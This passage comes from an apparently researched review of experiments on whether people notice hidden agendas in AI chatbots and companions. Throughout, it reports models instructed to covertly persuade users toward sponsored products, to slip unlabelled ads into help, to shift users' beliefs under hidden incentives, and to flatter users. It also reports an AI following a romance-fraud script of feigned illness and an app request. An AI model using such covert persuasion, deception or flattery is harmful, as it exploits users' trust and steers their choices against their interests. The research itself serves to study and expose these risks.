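One group used an ordinary search page that listed the sponsored books first. The other four groups talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. For the first of these, the chatbot listed the sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. For the second, it had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. For the third, it had the same instructions, but people saw a warning at the start and a "Sponsored" label beside each sponsored book. For the fourth, it had instructions to persuade people without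 letting them notice.

After choosing, participants said whether they had perceived any bias, and those who said yes were asked to name the books the system had favoured. Each person's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had perceived no bias. The detection score is the average of these scores across the group.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
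|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time, so the search page had little or no effect. Talking to a chatbot made no clear difference either. Choices changed sharply only when the chatbot had a goal, and the size of that change did not differ significantly among the five models.

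Detection scores were low mainly because few people became suspicious. Those who did were fairly good at working out what the chatbot was promoting. Of the people exposed to open persuasion, 22.3% reported any bias, and about 80% of the books those people named were sponsored. With covert persuasion, 14.6% reported bias, and 68% of the books they named were sponsored. This fits Levine's view that people believe what they hear unless something prompts them to consider a lie.

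But the experiment had no honest shop for comparison. Even the search page favoured the sponsored books, and the published scores imply that about 12% of its users reported bias, though they were poor at naming which books it favoured. Some people would presumably suspect any online shop, so the 14.6% who suspected the covert chatbot may include many who would also have suspected an honest one.

Hiding the goal made the chatbot less persuasive. The covert version persuaded 40.7% of participants, compared with 61.2% for the version that didn't hide its goal, largely because its descriptions favoured the sponsored books less. A companion app could still push this gently because, unlike a shop with one chance to make a sale, it has another chance every evening.

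Salvi and colleagues also found that the two persuasion techniques most strongly associated with success both made the unsponsored books look worse. The chatbot added caveats and warnings to its descriptions of these books, or described them so flatly that they sounded unappealing. The models rarely made claims that the catalogue could show to be false, and much more often made claims that it could neither confirm nor refute, for instance about a book's cultural importance. The models chose these techniques in response to each conversation, so the association doesn't prove that the techniques caused people's choices. But it suggests that users might look at how an AI system treats the options it isn't promoting. A companion could encourage the woman to stay home without ever criticising her sister, by asking eager questions about every evening she spends at home and saying very little about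 the evenings she spends out.

### Why the "Sponsored" labels did so little

The group with labels knew from the start that the chatbot would promote some of the books, and could see which ones, but 55.5% still chose a sponsored book. That was 5.7 points lower than with unlabelled persuasion, a difference that was not statistically significant. With groups of this size, the results are compatible with anything from no effect to a reduction of about 12 points. Salvi and his colleagues ran the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with newly recruited participants, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable.

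The detection score of 35.1% seems surprisingly low, given that labels beside the books disclosed the promotion. Salvi and his colleagues suspect that people read the label as a fact about the book and did not connect it with the chatbot's praise. Alternatively, some participants may have noticed the labels but not counted openly declared promotion as bias. On either explanation, people can know that a recommendation is paid for without recognising how the conversation is steering them toward it.

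Participants could also give up their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept it, and the groups did not differ significantly, so people the chatbot had persuaded seemed to want their books as much as anyone else did. Participants then learned which books were sponsored and chose again. The share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three groups exposed to persuasion and by one point in the search group, though this could be chance.

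Salvi and his colleagues take this as evidence that the chatbot had really convinced the participants. That is plausible, but the participants had little to regret. The sponsored books were a random selection, so on average they were no worse than the others, and no one could lose more than a cheap e-book. Someone who learns that an AI companion has talked her out of seeing her friends for a year has much more reason to change her mind.

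### Advertisements inside ordinary help

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, studied promotion in tasks where users would be less likely to look for it than when shopping, when they expect to be sold something. They told 179 people that the study was about a chatbot's personality, and had them use the chatbot for about half an hour on tasks such as writing a story, planning meals or drafting a cover letter. One version had no advertisements. Another worked products into its answers without saying so, and a third did the same but displayed a small "Sponsored" link under the answers that contained advertisements.

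Products came up nearly eight times in an average conversation. In the groups that received advertisements, between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertisements. One participant said, "I felt like it was just giving suggestions." Another had asked for a story, and the mention of Marvel in it seemed to fit. About half of the people whose chatbot displayed the "Sponsored" link said they hadn't noticed it.

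These participants saw the words meant to influence them but did not recognize the words' purpose. The same could easily happen with an AI companion. A user may remember every time it mentioned the premium plan and still think it was trying to be useful.

The hidden advertisements didn't make the chatbot less likeable. The GPT-4o version with unlabelled advertisements received the highest ratings for helpfulness and credibility. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, write that the advertisements made the chatbot 3% to 4% worse at many tasks, yet many users preferred its answers and found them friendlier. Participants could not tell from using the chatbot that they disliked this kind of advertising, but once they learned what the study was about, they called it manipulative and intrusive.

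Some people did notice the advertising. One participant found it "fairly obvious" because most chatbots didn't behave that way. This person could compare the chatbot with others, which a user with only one companion may not be able to do.

A commercial system might be harder to detect. A company could choose to advertise only once a week, while the experimental chatbot did so whenever the conversation gave it a relevant opening. Tang and colleagues also note that their chatbot had only half an hour to learn about each user, and that longer use would allow closer targeting. But months of use would also give users time to notice that the same brand kept coming up.

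### Changed beliefs and visible tactics

A company may gain more from an AI companion that changes what a user believes than from one that sells her a product. A user who comes to think that an AI can replace her friends may keep subscribing without further persuasion. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested this kind of influence on 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant chose an everyday question to discuss with GPT-4o, such as whether to start investing or what to do about feeling lonely. Before and after the five-to-ten-turn conversation, participants rated how much they agreed with a related statement, from 0 to 100. For the loneliness question, the statement was that AI can provide emotional or mental health support.

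Participants talked to either a neutral assistant or one with a hidden incentive. The incentive could be harmful, such as making the user dependent on AI, or beneficial, such as encouraging healthy ways of coping. Harmful incentives doubled the odds that a person's belief would move in the harmful direction. Across the whole study, beliefs moved by an average of about 16 points, counting shifts in either direction, although many people's beliefs hardly moved. Shen and colleagues found almost the same average when they repeated the experiment with 115 people and a Google model.

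The beneficial incentives make this experiment unusual. The model was told to conceal its aim and given the same manipulative tactics whether it was trying to help the user or exploit her. A user who sensed only that it was steering her could not have told whether it was helping or exploiting her. Shen and her colleagues asked participants how manipulative the assistant had been but did not report the answers, so the experiment measures how far people resisted the influence, not how many recognised it.

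The assistants' hidden incentives were recognisable in the conversations. Human raters read a small sample and scored how strongly the assistant had pursued a hidden incentive, on a scale from 1 to 5. The assistants with an incentive averaged 4.5 and the neutral ones 1.4. Unlike a user in the middle of a conversation about her own loneliness, the raters were looking for an incentive and could read the whole conversation calmly after it ended.

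Knowing common manipulation tactics may not be enough, however. Shen and her colleagues had an AI model apply four existing methods for detecting manipulation and persuasion to the conversations. Scores for particular tactics, lies or ethical failings barely correlated with how much a participant's belief had changed. A rating of overall persuasiveness correlated slightly better, at 0.14. If people detect roughly what these methods detect, a user who has learned to spot guilt trips and false urgency could catch a clumsy attempt that had no effect on her but miss the conversation that changed her mind.

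### Flattery and apparent goodwill

The experiments described so far gave the model something to promote. A companion that has learned to win approval may promote only the user's opinion of herself. In the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter users too much. In one of their two experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half talked to a version instructed to treat their conduct as reasonable and justified, and half to a version instructed to treat it as neither.

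The people with the flattering chatbot were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the quality of its answers 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Their moral trust in it was 9% higher. That score was based on six qualities, including being genuine and having goodwill, so people saw more of what looks like sincere care in a chatbot that was instructed to take their side.

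Part of that gap may reflect annoyance with the other chatbot, which was instructed to find fault. The second experiment partly addresses this problem. In it, 804 people read about someone else's dispute, in which most earlier readers had judged that person to be in the wrong. The participants then read an AI answer that either took the person's side or agreed with the earlier readers. The flattering answer again scored higher for quality and trust, although this time the critical answer was closer to what people generally thought.

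Participants who talked to the flattering chatbot described it as "objective" and "fair", and they mentioned objectivity about as often as those who talked to the critical one, so they evidently did not take agreement as a sign of bias. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences might shift if people noticed the flattery, since people lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. According to the news site The Decoder, the journal *Science* published a version of this research in 2026 that includes three experiments.

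These results are a problem for the woman with the AI companion, because she can't see how it was trained and will probably judge its motives partly by whether it seems to be on her side. Companies that train models on users' approval reward the behaviour that gives this impression.

### From one conversation to many

The bookshop experiment can't show how many people would notice open persuasion over a longer period, because each person had only one conversation. In that conversation, 22.3% noticed. If every further conversation gave each person the same independent chance of noticing, about 92% would have noticed after ten. But if the 22.3% are simply the sort of people who notice such things, the figure would still be 22.3% after ten conversations, or after three hundred. The true figure probably lies somewhere in between, since people tend to repeat their errors about the same partner.

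The only sign of a trend over time comes from a study by Sabour and his colleagues, in which participants worked through three dilemmas in about an hour. In the emotional dilemmas, people became somewhat more likely to shift toward a harmful option as the session went on, though the trend was not quite statistically significant. The researchers suggest that an initial reluctance to take an AI's advice on emotional matters may wear off, but tiredness could also explain the trend.

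An hour is too short for most of what might matter in a friendship with an AI companion. Participants can't have the same small doubt again a week later and start to see a pattern. They also don't have time to become loyal to the system, or to confide so much in it that they would hate to find out they were wrong about it. Salvi and his colleagues expect that repeated use could either strengthen an AI's influence as trust accumulates or make people more sceptical. The "Day" study lasted a month, which allowed more time for both.

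Real users can also leave, whereas participants in a short experiment usually stay to the end because the researchers pay them. Users who realize that a companion's care serves another goal may cancel early, so suspicion could appear to fall over time even if none of the remaining users had become more trusting.

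## Experiments lasting a week to a month with a concealed AI partner or plan

Two experiments gave people time to notice something odd, talk to the same system again the next day and change their minds. In one, people texted for a week with an AI agent they mistook for a human. In the other, people talked on and off for about a month to a chatbot they knew was an AI, but they didn't know it had goals for each conversation. Of the known experiments, these two come closest to testing whether long contact exposes a hidden motive.

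### A week of texting with an undisclosed AI

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI system could take over the trust-building stage of a romance fraud. They recruited volunteers, mostly from a university community, and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each, and believed both were human. One was a person the researchers had trained for six hours, and the other was an AI agent. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished.

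Both partners kept the conversation friendly rather than romantic, and both followed a seven-day plan based on fraudsters' playbooks. The AI's plan started with small talk about food, work and hobbies. On the fourth day the AI claimed to be ill, which gave the participant a reason to feel sorry for it. On the fifth it said it was helping a friend improve an app, and on the seventh it asked the participant to install that app. The app was harmless, and the request stood in for a fraudster's invitation to invest.

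At the end of the week, participants filled in questionnaires about each partner. They trusted the AI more overall (p = 0.007, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time). The difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004), which the AI was following a plan to exploit. The difference in trust in the partner's reliability, such as whether it would keep a promise, could have been due to chance (p = 0.076). One item on emotional trust was close to a question about motive. Participants rated how far they agreed that, if the partner knew what hurt their feelings, they "would never worry they would use that against me".

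More participants also installed the app the AI recommended (ten, or about 46%) than the one the human partner recommended (four, or 18%). With so few people, the gap could be due to chance. If nobody installed both apps, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large nearly one time in five. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, it would do so only about one time in 30. The requests also differed, since the AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle game. And because both partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, some people may have installed an app to help the researchers.

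The AI may have won trust mainly by paying more attention. Participants sent it 70% to 80% of all their messages. One called it "a very good listener", and another said its company was "almost addictive". The human partners were university staff who took part as one of their regular duties, and Gressel and colleagues point out that the staff lacked a real fraudster's months of practice. The experiment shows that an AI can win more trust than briefly trained staff, but it didn't test how an AI would compare with an experienced fraudster or a friend.

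The experiment also tested whether people would spot an AI and do what it asked, not whether they would spot its motive. The human partner had the same hidden plan as the AI, so a participant who worked out on the first day which partner was human could still have wrongly believed that this person was texting out of friendship. Because neither partner was sincere, participants could not compare a sincere partner with an insincere one. The questionnaires did not ask what either partner wanted.

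### Recognition in hindsight

Some participants briefly doubted that the AI was human, usually because it seemed to know so much. Nearly all of them decided it was human after all. One became suspicious because of "how nice and caring his answers are", and asked her partner whether he was using AI to write them. He said he was typing between work projects, and she believed him. When the AI forgot a participant's name or introduced itself a second time, it apologised for being forgetful, and people accepted that.

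After the questionnaires, the researchers told participants that one of their two partners had been an AI and asked which. Twenty of the 22 chose correctly, which would happen by guessing less than once in 10,000 tries. The conversations must therefore have contained signs of which partner was the AI, but the participants had still confided in it for a week.

This is hindsight recognition, which means seeing the signs of deception only after being told about it. Gressel and colleagues think the most likely explanation is hindsight bias, the tendency to reinterpret the past in light of what one has since learned. On this account, participants noticed oddities during the week but explained them away, then saw them as obvious clues once they learned an AI had been involved.

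But the same pattern could arise without any distortion of memory. Suppose an AI would be ten times as likely as a person to send the first partner's messages, and equally likely to send the second partner's. Someone who began the week thinking there was a 1% chance that the first partner was an AI should end it at about 9%, and could reasonably go on treating him as human. When the researchers tell her that exactly one of her partners is an AI, her starting estimate becomes 50%, and the same messages raise it to 91%, which happens to be the share of participants who chose correctly.

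The announcement also hinted at the answer by describing the AI as "designed to build trust". A participant could have answered correctly just by naming the more attentive partner.

Either way, a good score after the announcement is poor evidence that people would have worked out the truth without it. The woman who writes to her companion every night gets no such announcement, and she has no second companion to compare it with. If a newspaper revealed that her app had been steering its users, she might remember signs of it, possibly real ones, that she had seen for months without drawing that conclusion.

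### A month with "Day"

For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) recruited 22 adults, with an average age of 24, to chat with "Day", a companion they had built. They told participants in the consent form that Day was an AI chatbot that mimicked human behaviour, but concealed how its conversations were planned. Before each session, another model read the whole chat history and wrote a psychological profile of the participant, a list of memories, advice on how to talk to them and goals for the next conversation. The goals for one participant included understanding the roots of their guilt and how it affected their relationships.

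The researchers also gave Day a general strategy, switching between two on fixed dates in the summer of 2025. One was to keep exploring a single topic in depth, and the other was to get bored and move on. Of the participants, 18 encountered both.

Participants used Day over about 26 days on average, but they talked to it for only 3.4 hours in total, across about nine sessions. Participants in the week-long experiment spent at least 1.75 hours with each partner, so the two studies differ less in exposure than their lengths suggest. By comparison, 300 ten-minute conversations would take 50 hours.

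Afterwards, each participant reread their own messages with a researcher and picked out moments that interested them. They then saw excerpts from other people's conversations with Day. Finally, the researchers showed them the profile, the memories, the advice and the goals.

Half the participants (11 of 22) said Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, mainly because it asked so many questions. One felt "pushed" and needed time to relax. Another said she had just been following along while Day controlled the conversation. Four people liked Day's initiative, including a man who found it better than people at asking follow-up questions.

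With so few participants, the share of similar people who would sense an agenda could be anywhere from about 31% to 69%. It is also unclear how many of the 11 had detected anything, because every version of Day had goals, and a chatbot without goals might also have asked a lot of questions and seemed to have an agenda. The 11 said this in an interview, with their old messages in front of them, which is not how people normally use a companion app.

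They sensed that Day was steering them, but few seem to have known toward what. One participant, whose field was machine learning, said afterwards, "I had no clue Day would have conversational goals." The suspicion didn't stop people from following Day's suggestions. Twelve did so, including one who took his girlfriend to a bookshop because Day had proposed it.

### How people reacted to the goals

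Yun and colleagues report that all 22 participants reinterpreted the relationship after they saw the goals, though some changed their view much less than others. Seeing the plan spoiled the experience for some people, but one woman said it didn't matter at all, since nobody needs to know how a vacuum cleaner works to use it. Another woman concluded that Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation". A man was glad that Day had a plan, because it stopped the conversation from going flat, but he would rather not have known about it. He worried that he would now keep looking for "hooks".

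Several participants discovered that they had misread Day's behaviour. One had believed that "it learned I didn't want to go deeper", when Day had switched on a schedule to a strategy that never went deeper. Half of the participants looked back more critically at moments like this, and three laughed at themselves for changing their own behaviour to try to influence Day.

Even so, 16 of the 22 thought Day responded to them. They were at least partly right, because it did adapt to their tone, their language and what they had told it. But a system can respond closely to a user while pursuing a hidden goal, and its responsiveness may even help it achieve that goal. Responsiveness is therefore not proof that a companion has no other aim.

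In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) interviewed largely the same people about whether an AI can understand what matters to a person. Thirteen of the 20 participants left convinced that AI can understand human values, but only 35% agreed that it can have them. Many were impressed by a chart of everything they had told Day, but one called it "sneaky" and said that Day had seemed like a person while "taking notes" in the background. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of someone to deceive or misdirect them. The participants' distinction between understanding values and having them is a useful defence against this, because a companion can know what a user cares about without caring about it too.

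The knowledge that an AI has goals may also fade from how people think about it. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) looks back on the study and notes that participants went on saying things like "Day wanted depth" after they had seen the instructions. One bond did break, because Day changed and not because of a motive. A woman who had built a warm rapport with Day in Italian found one day that it had forgotten everything and changed gender, and she felt that she had lost her "bestie". Like Replika's users, she noticed the change at once.

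### What raised suspicion and what quieted it

Participants in the two experiments noticed different warning signs, partly because they were looking for different things. Those who thought they were texting a human noticed signs of a machine, while those who knew they were talking to a machine noticed when it pushed them or pretended to be human.

| What people noticed | How they took it | Would a more polished system still do it? |
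|---|---|---|
| Day kept asking questions | They felt pushed, and half sensed an agenda | Yes, if its goal depends on the answers, but less obviously |
| Day returned to old topics | Eight people found this fake or scripted | Less often |
| Day claimed to have made coffee or eaten lunch | Five people objected, and some trusted it less | No, a developer can easily stop it |
| The texting partner knew a great deal and was unusually kind | Some briefly doubted that it was human | Yes, but users of companion apps already know that they are talking to an AI |
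| The texting partner forgot a name | They accepted an apology | Rarely |

The same behaviour could raise or lower suspicion. Thirteen of Day's users became more confident and open when it remembered details about them, but one found its memory unsettling because no friend would remember so much. Forgetting made the texting partner seem human, but Day's forgetting ended the Italian speaker's friendship with it.

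Simple reassurance often worked. When the participant asked her texting partner about AI, his denial should have counted for little, since a human would have denied it too. She seems to have been persuaded by the details of ordinary life he shared, such as his work projects, his favourite food and the parents he missed. Victims of human romance fraud in *When Suspicion Becomes Detection* (2026) likewise explained away doubts that had built up from many small irregularities.

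Users sometimes reassured themselves about Day. When one woman mentioned a trauma, Day said it was bored, as its instructions at the time encouraged. She took this as a sign of resilience rather than dismissal, and adjusted what she talked about. In the study of values, Day concluded that a man cared little about his country's security, and explained that he had never mentioned it. He had said the opposite in a questionnaire, but after reading the explanation he began to think Day was right. A fluent explanation can evidently make people doubt their own account of themselves, and it might also make them doubt their suspicions about an AI.

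Most of these warning signs are better evidence of how well a system works than of what it is for. A companion that truly acted for its user's good could also return too often to the same topic or claim to have had lunch, so fixing these flaws would remove little evidence of motive. Fixing them may still have a drawback, because irritation makes users step back and think about what the system is doing.

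The persistent questions are different because they came from Day's goal of learning about people. A developer could make them less frequent and more graceful, but couldn't remove them without giving up that goal. Similarly, a companion that has learned to keep subscribers must sometimes act to keep them. As it gets better at this, it needs to act less often, and each attempt looks more like affection. Both experiments used models from 2025, and newer ones are likely to make fewer of the obvious mistakes.

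Participants may have learned more from seeing other people's conversations than they would have from another week with Day. When they saw these conversations in the interview, before the researchers had disclosed anything, participants often began to ask whether responses they had thought personal were part of a pattern. This modestly supports the idea that users can learn more by comparing conversations with each other than by using the system for longer. However, the researchers had chosen the excerpts to show contrasts, and they did not measure how many people guessed correctly.

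### Related experiments

Researchers have also concealed an AI for shorter periods, or for months but without a relationship. In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), 20 people each chatted for up to ten minutes with a researcher who was their friend or colleague and with an AI imitating that researcher. They picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds, which is not clearly better than guessing. The paper also cites a study in which such imitations did much worse with acquaintances than with strangers, so familiarity may still help people spot an impostor. These results concern recognizing who is writing, which is a different problem from knowing the writer's motives.

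In a longer deception, researchers from the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum from November 2024 to March 2025. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the comments and reports that some accounts claimed professional expertise or invented personal traumas. But the accounts argued with users in public threads, so nobody had a long friendship with one of them.

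Other experiments followed people's relationships with an AI that had no hidden motive. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people felt closer to a model and told it more about themselves over successive sessions. A four-week trial of relationship-seeking AI also tracked attachment. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes that Turing tests, in which people try to tell a machine from a human, last only minutes, while the evidence on long-term companions comes from observation rather than experiment.

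### The study that is still missing

To test whether time helps people judge an AI's care, researchers would need to randomly assign them either a companion that serves only their interests or one that also serves a hidden goal, such as prolonging use. The two companions would have to be equally warm and competent in ordinary conversation, and differ only when the user's interests conflict with the hidden goal, for instance when the user wants to spend less time with the companion, has made a new friend or asks whether the paid version is worth it. Neither Day nor the texting experiment had an honest version for comparison.

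The study should last at least several months. In their later paper, Yun and colleagues call for research lasting a year or more, though their question is whether people's view of themselves drifts when an AI keeps describing that view to them. Over a year, illness, new relationships and money troubles could also create conflicts of interest without researchers having to stage them.

Before researchers disclose anything, participants should say in their own words what the companion is trying to achieve, as participants in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* did after a single conversation. They should then estimate the probability that it has an undisclosed aim. Researchers could then compare what people suspected at the time with what they later remember suspecting, to separate hindsight bias from doubts that were too weak to act on. Repeated questions might make people suspicious, so one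 group should answer only at the end.

Twenty-two people are far too few for this. If users judged their companions correctly 60% of the time, about 200 participants would have to complete the study for researchers to have a good chance of telling that apart from guessing. At the week-long experiment's drop-out rate, researchers would have to enrol about 290 people, and more to measure improvement from one month to the next.

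Participants should also be free to stop using the companion without losing their payment. Gressel and colleagues required 15 minutes a day, and Yun and colleagues required eight sessions, so participants who found the system off-putting had a reason to continue. Researchers would have to ask people who quit why they did, because quitting out of suspicion is a mistake if the companion is caring, but those who quit an exploitative one may have been the most perceptive people in the sample.

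The hardest choice in designing a year-long study is which hidden goal to give the AI. Gressel and colleagues stopped after seven days partly to limit the emotional harm of attachment and deception, and a year could cause much more. An ethics board would more readily approve a mild goal, such as steering users toward a harmless product. But a mild goal would create fewer serious conflicts with users' interests and give users less reason to care whether the AI's care is genuine, so the study might underestimate how well people can tell when more is at stake.

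Companies may be better able than universities to run such a study. Yun and colleagues point out that when a provider tests different versions of a chatbot in the background, users can mistake the differences for a change in its mood. A company that runs such tests already assigns people to different versions of a companion and knows which ones it chose because they kept subscribers longer. It could ask users of those versions and of the others what they think their companion wants, although it would have little commercial reason to publish the result.

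## Trials and surveys of how trust and attachment to AI change over time

Companies have not yet published a study of whether people can detect a planted goal in an AI system over time, but researchers have followed people through weeks of conversation with systems that had no such goal. They asked how close people felt to the system and how much they liked, trusted or missed it. The answers show how feelings change with continued contact, but not whether time helps people detect a hidden motive, because there was none to detect. A user who has grown fond of a companion has less reason to look for signs that its care serves another goal, and would lose more by finding them.

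### Four weeks with warm and cold models

In the largest of these trials, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some versions were relationship-seeking, meaning they disclosed "feelings", showed personal interest and tried to build a bond. Others were cold and formal.

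Kirk and colleagues varied a chatbot's warmth by changing the model's internal activations, the numbers that represent a text inside the model while it composes a reply. Developers often make a chatbot warmer with a written instruction instead. Using thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and one cold, the researchers trained a list of numbers called a steering vector. Adding this vector to the activations at one layer made warm replies more likely, and subtracting it made cold ones more likely. They multiplied the vector by λ, which they set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where 0 left the model unchanged.

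This method also kept participants from changing the model's manner by asking it to behave differently. The researchers simulated users who asked models to act more like a tool or a close friend. Models given only a written instruction shifted by about four points on a ten-point warmth scale, while the steered model barely changed.

The trial randomized each participant's dose, whether they discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Participants rated the model from 0 to 100 after each conversation and answered questions about attachment every Friday.

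| What participants rated | Lead of warm over cold models, averaged over the month | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | 7.4 points | Fell by 0.17 a session for warm models, rose by 0.19 for cold ones |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 points (no clear difference) | No clear change in the gap |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 points | Fell by 1.7 a week overall, slightly faster for warm models |
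| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points | Rose by 1.9 a week overall, slightly faster for warm models |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 points | No clear change after the first week |

In the first session, people found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Slightly more than half of the change came from people finding the cold models more engaging, and the rest came from people finding the warm models less engaging.

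People felt less understood as the weeks went by, whichever model they had. They also grew sadder when each week's conversations ended, but mainly in the final week, when they were about to lose the model, so the sadness may have been a reaction to parting more than a steadily deepening bond. The warm models kept most of their lead in making people feel understood, which shrank by only about two points between the first week and the fourth at the rates Kirk and colleagues report.

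To check these ratings against behaviour, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would shut down and offered them a last conversation. 44% stayed to say goodbye, though they earned nothing extra for it. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to the model in only one session. People were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the longer contact may not fully explain the difference.

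Kirk and colleagues also looked at each person's trend. For 45% of participants, liking and sadness at parting both rose, and for 18% both fell. Another 23% grew sadder at parting while liking the model less, which the researchers compare to the early signs of dependency. They estimate that giving 23 people a warm model instead of a cold one would produce one more person with this pattern. If the warm model also discussed personal matters, 11 people would be enough. These figures count any rise or fall, however small, so the 23% were not necessarily becoming addicted.

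### Why moderate warmth attached people most

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship were all highest at λ = 0.5, rather than with the warmest model (λ = 1), which people liked less. Kirk and colleagues suggest that displays of emotion or claims of lived experience put people off when they go beyond what people expect from a machine. *CompanionSim* (2026) similarly found that American raters had less trust in chatbots that claimed a relationship with the user.

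People's dislike of gushing therefore gives them some defence, but it may protect them very little from a commercial companion. The woman with the AI companion might leave a harmless one because it is clumsy and effusive, then settle with a more measured one that would exploit her. A company that kept whichever version its users missed most would end up with a moderately warm one, even if nobody decided to hide anything. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that models became more relationship-seeking each year. The typical 2025 model matched a steering dose of about 0.28, more than halfway from the unsteered model to the dose that produced the most attachment.

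### Did people see through the warmth, or tire of it?

Participants may have partly recognised the warm models' pretence. The models simulated emotion and claimed experiences they could not have had, much like Day's claim to have eaten lunch, which some of its users objected to. Participants also felt less understood over time, and the decline was a little faster with the warm models. Their ratings of how helpful the models were showed no similar decline, so their opinion of the models had not worsened in every respect.

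The other possibility is that the novelty wore off. A joke or a tender remark is less striking the twentieth time, even when it is sincere. This more easily explains why people also came to feel less understood by the cold models, which showed no affection to see through. Conversations about personal matters also started out more likeable than political ones but lost much of that advantage during the month, regardless of the model's manner.

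People who had talked to warm models went on seeing them as relatively friend-like, and at the end they were 5.8 points more interested in future AI companionship than people who had talked to cold ones. It can still be true that they saw through the warmth, because someone can recognise a performance and still enjoy it or miss it. Many victims of romance fraud, for example, stay attached to an invented lover after learning the truth.

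Neither explanation accounts for why the cold models became more appealing over time. People may have learned how to get more out of them, or stopped expecting charm and begun to value directness.

Kirk and colleagues asked about enjoyment and attachment but not about whether the model's interest seemed sincere, so their data cannot show whether participants got bored or came to doubt the AI's warmth. Falling enjoyment is about equally likely under either explanation. An extra stage of the experiment could help distinguish them. In the third week, some participants could meet a new character, just as warm but with a different personality and different stories. If they had only been bored, their enjoyment should recover. If they had concluded that an AI's warmth isn't genuine, they would probably doubt the new character too.

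Even clear proof that people had recognized a model's warmth as simulated would be only modestly encouraging, because they could recognize this without knowing what its company trained it to do.

The same trial may also show how well people resist a model's influence. Each week, participants talked with the model about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity, and Kirk and colleagues are keeping those results for a separate paper. If a warm model's influence over donations grew while its appeal faded, losing enthusiasm for the model would do little to protect people from its influence.

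### What people bring to a new chatbot

In *Tailored to you*, 992 people asked a chatbot for advice about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day, five days in a row. Each day they found it more competent and useful and became more willing to take its advice, but they rated its answers equally appropriate throughout. By the end they were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert.

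On the first day, people whose model had instructions to personalise its answers were less willing to take its advice than people with an ordinary model. That gap narrowed over the week for the group whose model had information from a questionnaire. The researchers suggest that it may feel presumptuous when a system knows things about you before you have built rapport, and that this feeling fades with repeated contact. But the group whose model relied on memory was also reluctant on day one, when the model had nothing to remember yet, so the instructions themselves may have changed how the models talked.

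People who already have an AI companion also bring their feelings about it to the next one. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 110 users of Replika or Character.AI to chat once a week for four weeks with "Study Bot", which was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 instructed in a few sentences to be a companion that listens. Participants had already rated their own companion on 22 measures, including how humanlike it seemed and how attached they felt to it, and they then rated Study Bot on the same measures.

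After one conversation, participants rated Study Bot much like their own companion on most measures. Their ratings dropped in the second week, perhaps because they had noticed that it wasn't the companion they knew, but the gap began to close in the third. On a seven-point scale, the gap in attachment was 0.30 points in the first week, 0.79 in the second, 0.37 in the third and 0.24 in the fourth. By the fourth week, ratings of Study Bot and their own companion no longer differed clearly on 13 of the 22 measures. Participants still felt that their own companion was harder to replace, and they told it more intimate things.

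Hwang and colleagues found that how people saw their own companion strongly predicted how they saw Study Bot. This suggests that a user's attachment depends a good deal on the user, and that a generic chatbot can produce much of it within four conversations. If the woman moved to a rival companion whose company had quite different aims, she might feel nearly as close to it within a month or two, and her closeness would then be poor evidence of the motives behind either companion.

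Dropout makes the evidence for convergence less clear. Only 84 of the 110 people were still taking part in the fourth week, and those who disliked Study Bot may have left first. The smaller group also made any remaining difference harder to detect.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for ten minutes a day for three weeks. Those who most wanted company or support on the first day, before they knew which activity they would get, later saw Replika as more humanlike (a correlation of 0.40), but lonelier people did not. The wish for contact, more than isolation itself, seems to have led people to see a mind in the chatbot.

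People who saw Replika as more humanlike also thought it had done more good for their social lives (the correlation was 0.61 after one week and 0.71 after three). But they scored no better on a separate questionnaire about their social health, and the chatbot group scored no better or worse than the group playing word games. This matters because people who believe a companion is good for them may take that as a sign that it cares, and the belief had little connection with their questionnaire scores.

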